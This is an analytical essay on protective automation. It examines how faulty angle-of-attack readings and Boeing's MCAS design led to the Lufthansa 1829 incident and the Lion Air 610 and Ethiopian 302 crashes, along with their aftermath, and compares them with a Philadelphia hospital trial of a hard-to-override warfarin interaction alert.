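No simple rule for choosing among the three readings would have worked on both flights. Using the lowest would have prevented the dive on flight 1829, where the lowest reading was correct, but left flight 888T unprotected. Using the highest would have activated the protection on flight 888T but still put flight 1829 into a dive.

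The missed activation need not have been fatal. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces BEA's finding that the crew did not take account of the speeds in their test programme, and so did not stop before the stall. The aircraft slowed below the 107-knot minimum about seven seconds before the stall warning. The crew had also improvised the check at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000.

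In *Hands across the sea*, BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) described the crew as "demonstrating - rather than checking" the protection. A crew demonstrating a system expects it to work, but Airbus instructed test crews in its manual, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, to "anticipate the incorrect functioning of the system under test" and decide beforehand how to stop.

### A remedy that airlines had deleted

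The procedure that would have helped flight 1829 existed two years earlier. In 2012 all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 froze during a climb, and the stall protection activated. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), an emergency order for the A320 family, warned that pulling the stick fully back might not counteract the resulting dive. The accompanying procedure, which pacinolove posted on the forum, was to switch off two air-data units.

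EASA suspected that a new cone-shaped plate around the sensors had contributed to the freezing, so it applied the procedure only to aircraft with those plates. It told airlines to delete the procedure from their manuals once they had fitted flat plates. Another order gave them five months from February 2013 to remove the cone-shaped ones. Airlines should therefore have deleted the procedure from every A320-family manual by November 2014, and the crew of flight 1829 found nothing suitable in theirs.

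Replacing the suspect plates was reasonable, but they were not the reason frozen vanes could make an aircraft dive. Two vanes had also frozen on Flight 888T, for a different reason. A contributor to the forum thread linked the two cases nine days after EASA's order. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* lists "Ineffective Regulatory Oversight" among its labels for the Lufthansa incident. It gives no argument for that label, but the deleted procedure is good evidence that oversight was ineffective.

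After flight 1829, EASA applied the procedure to the whole A320 family and issued a similar order for the A330 and A340 (EASA, *Airplane Flight Manual*, 2014). The FAA estimated that changing the manual would cost $85 per aircraft.

In *Navigation* (2015), EASA next ordered airlines to fit a newer Thales sensor, designed to cope better with heavy rain, in the captain's and first officer's positions. It had found that two older makes, including the one on flight 1829, appeared more vulnerable to bad weather than the Thales model, but it let one of the older types stay in the standby position. Using different makes can reduce common-cause failures, but the two sensors that the computers normally used were still identical, so the benefit depended mainly on the Thales model freezing less often.

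Airbus also changed the software. A 2016 FAA rule required a version better at detecting blocked vanes, including several at once. It replaced the FAA's 2003 order on the software changes after the Bilbao accident. Further reports of multiple blockages led to another upgrade, which the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) made compulsory at a cost of up to $8,225 per aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to shorten the A320's deadline from 36 months to the 24 allowed for the other models, arguing that the risk was no less severe. The FAA kept the longer deadline, citing the overall risk to the fleet and the time needed to supply parts.

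## Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 (2018–2019): MCAS and the 737 MAX

The flight computers on Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 had three angle-of-attack readings to compare and still used wrong ones. The Boeing 737 MAX had only two angle-of-attack sensors, and an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used just one of them on each flight. On two flights within five months, the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose while the pilots were trying to raise it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Java on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

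### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX descends from an airliner that American regulators first approved in 1967. Boeing gave the MAX engines with larger fans and reshaped housings. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, Boeing found early in the design work that these engines would probably worsen the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack.

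Certification rules require that tighter manoeuvres take a harder pull on the controls. The controls must not become lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall, because that would make it easy for the pilot to pull too far. Boeing changed some of the aircraft's aerodynamics and added MCAS, which moved part of the tail so that the pilot would again have to pull harder. Boeing also had a commercial reason to make the MAX handle like the previous 737, because pilots qualified on the older aircraft would then not need simulator training to fly it.

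MCAS counts as protective automation because it acted unprompted to make a dangerous state less likely. Boeing describes it as a handling aid, not a stall-prevention system, and unlike Airbus's protections, it set no maximum angle of attack. But the handling rules exist partly to keep pilots from straying into a stall. KNKT also records that Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016 to improve the aircraft's behaviour in a stall and make a stall easier to identify.

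### One sensor and a repeating command

Pulling back on a 737's control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to a much larger surface, the horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser's angle determines how hard the pilot has to pull or push to hold the nose steady. Pilots adjust this angle, or trim the aircraft, by turning a cockpit wheel by hand or by using a thumb switch that runs the same electric motor MCAS used.

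It became active when three conditions held:

- The autopilot was off.
- The flaps were fully retracted.
- The measured angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on the Mach number.

MCAS used the angle-of-attack sensor on the same side as the active flight control computer. The left computer was active first after the aircraft was powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. The left sensor was faulty in both accidents, so MCAS would not have activated if the right computer had been active.

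Once active, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would then fall and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its original position. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, the measured angle did not fall, so the stabiliser stayed where MCAS had put it.

A pilot could stop or reverse the stabiliser movement with the thumb switch, but using the switch also reset MCAS. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS commanded nose-down again. It had a limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in each activation but no limit on the total. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time, within its limit, and the pilot reversed only 1.5, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees too far nose-down after four rounds. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral every time, which would have prevented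 this build-up.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard on the MAX while MCAS was active. A pilot's most natural response to a falling nose therefore no longer stopped the stabiliser.

The remaining defence was a pair of guarded switches that cut electrical power to the trim motor. Using them stopped MCAS for good, but it also disabled the thumb switch, so the pilots had to trim with the hand wheel.

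### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. Boeing's pilots simulated an unwanted activation in late 2012, and the company rated the hazard as "major". That category is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and covers failures that might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload.

In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers. The limit at high Mach numbers hardly changed, at 0.65 degrees. Boeing kept the system's hazard rating of "major".

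MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees in three seconds, so the 0.6-degree movement in the original design took 2.2 seconds and the 2.5-degree movement in the revised design took 9.3. Boeing assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. The original movement was over by then, so a slower response made it no larger. In the revised design, a pilot who responded at three seconds stopped the movement about a third of the way through, and each further second of delay let the stabiliser move further.

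The three-second assumption was also a poor guide to how pilots behave. Under FAA guidance on autopilot failures, which KNKT cites, a test pilot who has noticed a failure in the climb or cruise must wait at least three seconds before starting to correct it, so that the test does not depend on an unusually quick pilot. That minimum delay is not evidence that pilots will act within three seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reported that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

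Boeing justified keeping the rating by arguing that the high-speed case was more severe and that the limit in that case had barely changed. That argument is weaker near the ground, where a low Mach number can still mean a high airspeed. Flight 610 exceeded 300 knots, only about half the speed of sound, while below 5,000 feet. KNKT's account of the low-speed case is inconsistent. It reports in one passage that Boeing evaluated a full low-speed activation in the simulator and rated it "minor", but concludes in its analysis that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees.

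In its simulator tests, Boeing imitated an MCAS failure only by moving the stabiliser. In a real sensor failure, the false angle of attack would also set off a stall warning and make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. Pilots would have to identify the trim problem among these other symptoms. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim each one out.

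The rating also determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. Only hazards rated "hazardous" or "catastrophic" required the two standard methods of looking for dangerous failures. One traces the effects of each part failing, and the other starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could produce it. KNKT thought the first method would have exposed the reliance on a single sensor. The lower rating rested on the assumption that pilots would cope, so Boeing did not have to do the analysis most likely to show how much it was asking of them.

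Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training, so the crew of flight 610 did not know about it and could not prepare for it, just as the pilots of SAS 751 had not known about Automatic Thrust Restoration. Indonesia's aviation regulator had heard of MCAS, because it came up in a briefing when the regulator's inspectors visited Boeing's factory in April 2017.

### The flight before

The aircraft that flew as Lion Air 610 had been in service for little more than two months when the captain's speed and altitude displays began to fail on 26 October 2018. Two days later, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement, a used part from another airline's 737, read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it.

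The test after installation should have caught the error. It required the engineer to hold the vane at the top, middle and bottom of its range and check the value a computer showed for each position. The engineer did not record the values. The engineer later gave investigators photographs, but one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived and others were of a different aircraft.

That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with 182 passengers. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran from takeoff until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain compared both pilots' displays with the standby instruments, worked out that his display was wrong, and handed control to the first officer. An off-duty Lion Air pilot in the cockpit's spare seat noticed that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to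 hold.

After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain concluded that the stabiliser was running away and used the cut-out switches. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. A few minutes later the captain turned the power back on, and the nose-down trimming returned almost immediately. He switched it off again, and the pilots trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

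The captain wrote in the aircraft's log that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed and that a warning light had come on, but he did not mention the stick shaker or the cut-out switches. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have led the mechanics to the right repair, but it was not available on this aircraft. Mechanics in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system and cleaned an electrical connector. The captain also filed an electronic report, describing the speed trim, an older function that uses the same motor as MCAS, as "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

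### Eleven minutes over Jakarta

Flight 610 took off with a new crew at about 6:20 a.m. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and the two pilots' instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain, who was flying, had more than 6,000 flight hours, and the first officer had more than 5,000.

Just under two minutes into the flight, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, faster than Boeing had assumed, but pulling no longer stopped the stabiliser. He called for the flaps to be extended again and then began to trim. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

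Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, although neither pilot could have known this. The aircraft flew for more than two minutes with some flap extended and climbed to about 5,000 feet. Then the flaps retracted and MCAS resumed. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of why the flaps retracted.

Over the next five minutes and 20 seconds, MCAS activated 21 times. The activations in KNKT's timeline lasted 4.6 seconds on average, and the captain trimmed the nose back up after each one. Only using the cut-out switches or extending the flaps could have stopped MCAS, but his trimming kept the stabiliser in a range where the aircraft remained controllable. To that extent, he did what Boeing had expected of pilots.

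The first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud while air traffic controllers repeatedly gave the crew new headings. The relevant checklist was for a runaway stabiliser, but a stabiliser that stops whenever the pilot trims does not look much like a runaway, and 737 pilots are used to seeing the speed trim function move the trim wheel after take-off.

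At 23:30:48 Universal Time the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's timeline contains no explanation to him of the trimming that had kept the aircraft level. The stabiliser was then at 4.8 units on the trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down trim. The first officer trimmed nose-up for three seconds, which brought it to 5.4 units. The next minute went as follows:

| Time | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Trim units after the automatic movement | Pull on the column |
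|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | Not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two parts | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ended | None | Not given | Not given |

In the first four rows, the automatic trim ran for 23 seconds and the first officer's for 10. He also trimmed at about half the rate of MCAS, recovering half a unit in four seconds before MCAS removed 2.1 units in the next eight.

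The first officer pulled hard on the control column throughout, with a recorded force of up to 103 lb (47 kg). Certification rules allow no more than 75 lb, even for a short effort with both hands. He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was on the radio asking for other traffic to be kept clear, answered that it was okay. The aircraft was soon descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the recording stopped at 23:31:54.

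KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and it also criticised the crew. The last of the nine contributing factors reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives is that the pilots did not effectively manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls, and that the same weaknesses had appeared in their training. The first officer's instructors had noted trouble with manual flying, stall recovery and identifying the right checklist.

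Those weaknesses probably affected the outcome, because the aircraft was under control until the handover and was lost a minute later. But both men had passed their checks and were legally qualified. If one qualified pilot can contain a false activation and another cannot, Boeing should not have relied on pilots as the main defence.

### Ethiopian 302

In November 2018 Boeing told airlines in a bulletin that pilots should use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trimming. The FAA made similar instructions compulsory. The pilots of flight 302 therefore had access to guidance that the Lion Air crew had lacked.

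Ethiopian 302, flying from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, was in the air for six minutes. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor began giving false readings and the left stick shaker started. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew tried to keep control by engaging the autopilot, which would have kept MCAS inactive, but the autopilot did not stay on. MCAS activated four times. The engines remained at take-off thrust throughout, so the aircraft kept gaining speed.

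The pilots of Ethiopian 302 recognised that the trim was at fault and used the cut-out switches. This stopped the stabiliser while it was still set well nose-down, so they had to bring it back with the hand wheel, which they could not turn. The aircraft was by then flying faster than its maximum operating speed. At high speed the airflow presses hard on the tail, and holding the elevators up to keep the nose from dropping adds to the load on the mechanism that the wheel drives.

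The crew then restored electrical power, which let them use the thumb switches again. They trimmed nose-up only briefly. MCAS activated again, and they could no longer hold the nose up with the column or the trim.

The Lion Air crew that landed safely in Jakarta the night before flight 610 had also restored power to the electric trim, and the nose-down trimming returned almost at once. They could switch it off again and continue by hand because they could still turn the trim wheel. The main differences between their flight and Ethiopian 302, where the same procedure failed, were the speed and how far the stabiliser was out of position. Boeing's bulletin mentioned that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces before cutting the power, but crews had to understand why they needed to do this first.

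### The dispute over the pilots

Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS alone for the crash of Flight 302. Their final report of December 2022, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS" due to a false angle of attack reading. The investigators called the activation unrecoverable.

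The American and French investigators, who had both taken part in the inquiry, objected publicly. The NTSB (2022) published its comments on the draft after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report. It accepted that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered. AINonline's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022) summarised the complaint as being that the report did not sufficiently consider the crew's performance. The French BEA made similar criticisms, and both agencies thought the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to thrust, speed and how the pilots worked together.

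The Ethiopian bureau and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The bureau suspected an electrical fault in the aircraft. The NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off, and complained that the bureau had omitted the evidence for this. The cause matters more for Boeing's production standards than for the design of MCAS. Birds hit aircraft often enough that a function able to put the nose down repeatedly should have tolerated the loss of one vane.

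Investigators on both sides had national interests at stake. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, Boeing is an American company, and an American agency had certified the 737 MAX. The BEA's support for the NTSB is therefore useful evidence that the objection about the crew had merit.

The strongest objection is about thrust. Pilots are taught to control their speed in almost any emergency, and a slower aircraft would probably have let the crew turn the trim wheel. In Ladkin's terms from the Warsaw case, both MCAS and the thrust setting could be necessary factors. "Unrecoverable" fairly describes only the last dive.

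The NTSB's point about information is weaker. It called the Ethiopian finding that MCAS documentation was missing misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators four months earlier. But the crew followed the central instruction in that information when they used the cut-out switches. They struggled to carry out the rest of the procedure while the stall warning shook the control column, the airspeed readings conflicted and they could not move the stabilizer by hand.

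Three crews faced a false MCAS activation, and only one, which had an extra pilot in the cockpit, landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but they cast serious doubt on an assessment that treated a correct and timely response as highly reliable.

### What the House committee found

The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months on their investigation. The committee's announcement of their findings, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

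JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main themes of the committee's findings. One was production pressure, since Boeing was competing with a new version of the Airbus A320. The committee's staff also criticised a "culture of concealment" towards regulators, airlines and pilots. Another was conflicted representation. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf, and the committee thought this had weakened the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

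The findings help explain why nobody corrected the assumptions about pilots. A manufacturer that wants to avoid simulator training has a reason to describe a new function as a small addition to an old one, and a regulator given that description has little reason to look more closely. The committee's Democratic majority produced the report, so its political judgements deserve some caution, but its conclusions about the technical assumptions agree closely with KNKT's.

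### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the aircraft stayed out of service for about 20 months. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS:

- It activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false high angle of attack.
- The pilot can always overcome its largest command by pulling on the column.

The first change would have prevented both accidents, because the left and right sensors disagreed widely. With only two sensors, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right, so MCAS has to switch off. This prevents a false activation, but MCAS may then be unavailable when it is needed. The tradeoff is reasonable because pilots should rarely need MCAS, and an aircraft without it would handle less well near a stall but still respond to the pilot.

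Comparing the sensors would not help if both failed in the same way, as two frozen vanes did on Lufthansa 1829. With the other two changes, MCAS might still wrongly lower the nose once in that case, but the movement could not accumulate and the pilots could hold the aircraft level with the column alone. This makes the redesign more robust than a better sensor by itself. It also restores the pilot's final authority, which Boeing had always claimed as a principle of its designs.

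Boeing also revised the manuals and pilot training to cover MCAS.

### The criminal case and the lawsuits

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. It alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026). Boeing admitted responsibility under an agreement that postponed prosecution. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

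In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, on condition that Boeing pay $1.1 billion and take remedial measures.

O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, without a trial. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he said that he had no authority to reject the government's decision, although the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Families of the victims appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026. It held that the department had respected their right to be consulted, and that the court had no jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal was in the public interest. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing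 Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court refused in May to rehear the case.

The court attributed both crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. This explanation fits the fraud charge, which concerned what Boeing had disclosed, but it is narrower than any the investigators gave. The crew of flight 302 had received information about MCAS, and MCAS would still have relied on one sensor even if pilots had been better informed.

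Families have also sued Boeing. In the third jury trial over flight 302, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

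## A hospital trial of drug alerts that doctors could not easily override

Investigators of the air accidents could only estimate what would have happened without the automation, often by running simulations, but a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals had a control group. Researchers led by Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to usual practice or to a drug alert designed to be hard to override. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010) reported in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* that clinicians dropped 57 per cent of the orders that set off the new alert, compared with 14 per cent under usual practice. But the alert delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the trial ended early.

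### How the alert worked

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the margin between too little and too much is narrow. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin*, a Swedish study, links this narrow margin to frequent serious side effects such as bleeding in the gut or brain. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, sold as Bactrim or Septra, slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so a previously safe dose can become too strong. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that researchers had shown to matter.

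Clinicians at both hospitals entered prescriptions into a computerised order system that could check a new order against the patient's other drugs. In such systems, a soft stop displays a warning that the clinician can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the order. Strom's team built a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician justified it in a deliberately inconvenient way.

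According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the alert appeared when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once. The clinician saw a pop-up message that the order could not go through because of a significant interaction. To proceed, the clinician could either telephone a pharmacist or enter in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

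Clinicians in the control group could place the order, and a pharmacist then phoned to warn them about the combination. The trial therefore compared the alert with a pharmacist's warning rather than with no safeguard.

### What the clinicians did

The trial ran from 9 August 2006 to 13 February 2007. The final analysis covered 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians (doctors in specialist training).

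| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin prescriptions | 3,167 | 3,630 |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole prescriptions | 1,036 | 993 |
| Separate alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 | 128 |

After statistical adjustment, the odds that a clinician reordered the drug were about an eighth as high with the alert as without it (odds ratio 0.12, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Even at the upper end of that interval, the odds with the alert would be only about a third as high.

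The researchers counted an order as a success if the clinician did not repeat it within ten minutes, whether or not the patient needed the drug. This measure may understate what the pharmacists achieved, because it would not have counted cases where a doctor changed the prescription after a pharmacist's call half an hour later. It also covers only prescriptions, so it does not show how many patients avoided bleeding because of the alert.

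### Four delayed treatments

Two patients waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through the order and had not called the pharmacist to follow up.

The researchers found these cases because the university's ethics board had made them look for harm, though the board had expected the harm to be among the patients whose doctors didn't get the alert. The board at first rejected the trial because it believed the alert was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from anyone would be unethical. Strom pointed out that this implied the hospital's normal care was unethical. The board then agreed to the trial on condition that the researchers monitor patients and stop if any were getting hurt.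 Without that monitoring, the trial might have reported only a success, since it would have counted a drug given three days late as a desired response.

Accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine reported that they did not, while Strom told HealthExec that the alert had "caused harm". In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston noted that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the best single drug for some dangerous infections. He judged that for patients with those infections, delaying the drug was riskier than the interaction.

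The four cases show that such an alert can delay necessary treatment, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often. Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 5 per cent. The comparison between the groups is also weak evidence that the alert caused the delays. If the alert had made no difference and four delays had fallen at random among the 342 alerts, all four would have landed in the alert group about one time in ten. Each delay followed a blocked order, which is better evidence that the alert was the cause.

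The four cases also do not show that the alert did more harm than good. If clinicians in the alert group had behaved like those in the control group, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111, so the alert accounts for about 85 extra dropped orders, compared with four known delays. Nobody knows how many of those patients would otherwise have bled, so we cannot tell whether the alert was worthwhile. Stopping the trial was still easy to defend, because the board did not need proof of net harm to act and the trial had only about three weeks left to run.

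### What the order system could not know

Under the definitions used for the aircraft, the alert was a refusal, not an override. The doctor could still get the drug by calling the pharmacist, much as a person can ask someone else when an AI model declines a medical question. Sullivan had no such alternative on Qantas 72. But if nobody calls the pharmacist, the patient still goes without the drug, as they would after an override.

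As at Warsaw, the data were accurate and the rule was at fault. Taking both drugs would indeed have raised these patients' risk of bleeding, but the rule did not account for the risk of going without one of them. To weigh the two risks, the system would have needed information on why the doctor wanted the drug, how urgent it was, whether another drug would do, and whether the doctor planned to test the patient's clotting more often.

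The rule allowed the combination without a phone call only for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. A doctor treating an existing infection had to phone, although delay was most dangerous for that patient. Good reasons for the combination were not very rare. Penn Medicine said that about 300 patients a year received both drugs, and gave people with HIV as an example of patients who may need the combination.

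### Alerts that almost everyone dismisses

Strom's team tested an alert that was hard to override because clinicians were ignoring the ones they could override easily, and clinicians still ignore such alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* examined Canadian hospital records and found that staff overrode 98 per cent of the 850,672 medication alerts the order system displayed in 2023.

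The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the correct ones. Billings described the same thing in pilots.

However, a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that clinicians may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they have made a justified clinical decision. In the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The reasons clinicians entered did little to explain the difference, since one of the most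 common was "Will monitor".

It is also uncertain whether interaction alerts protect patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight studies good enough to include, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That range is consistent with a useful benefit, no effect or some harm.

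### Whether harder stops do better

Harder stops clearly change more prescriptions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose software sorts doubtful prescriptions into three levels. It flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024:

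| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so the prescriptions at each level may have differed in other ways. The outcome also has the same defect as the ten-minute measure in Philadelphia, because it counts every blocked prescription as a success without measuring the patient's health.

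The pharmacists' decisions suggest that the software was often too strict. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription at the warning level and a pharmacist was online, the prescription went to the pharmacist. Pharmacists decided on 1,089 of these prescriptions and approved 868 (about 80 per cent), all of which a mandatory stop would have blocked. Doctors had presumably contested the warnings they thought most clearly wrong, so the software's overall error rate was probably lower.

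Some studies report that hard stops have helped patients. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises an earlier review of 32 articles by researchers at Yale University. Individual studies found fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs. Three of the four studies that compared hard stops with soft ones found the hard ones more effective, but none compared how often each led to harm.

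The Yale review also found clinicians evading hard stops. At one hospital they avoided a form because it contained a hard stop, and in another study they appeared to have entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered it. Entering false data can leave a patient less protected than dismissing a warning would, because it also makes the record wrong.

The most recent broad review is favourable to alerts but does not settle the question of hard stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) examined 69 studies, most of them on alerts that interrupt the clinician and require a response. Prescribing improved in 58 of them. Only 11 studies measured patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. Most of the studies fell short of the reviewers' quality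 criteria, and results were less encouraging in the more rigorous designs. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reached a similar view in *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*. It found moderately strong evidence that decision-support software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. The agency could not easily estimate the net effect because researchers have generally reported benefits and harms in different studies. Unusually, the Philadelphia trial recorded some of both.

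### Safeguards

Strom advised hospitals to use hard stops only when there is no alternative. His example was isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. A hard stop is safer in that case because almost no information missing from the order system could justify the prescription. Combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was a well-documented danger, but there were too many legitimate exceptions for a hard stop.

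Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) recommends that a committee drawn from several professions assess any proposed alert, then review it one, three and six months after its introduction. The committee would check how often the alert appears, how often clinicians override it and whether it has the intended effect. The Philadelphia alert would have looked excellent by those measures. A hospital also has to follow up the patients whose orders the system blocked to find the delays.

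The rules need regular review because they can misfire for mundane reasons. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that was meant to identify patients at risk of suicide but relied on old diagnoses in the patient's record, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. A small edit to a rule can also greatly increase the number of alerts. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital revised the dosage rule for one children's nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions for it a month, and in May it flagged 3,022.

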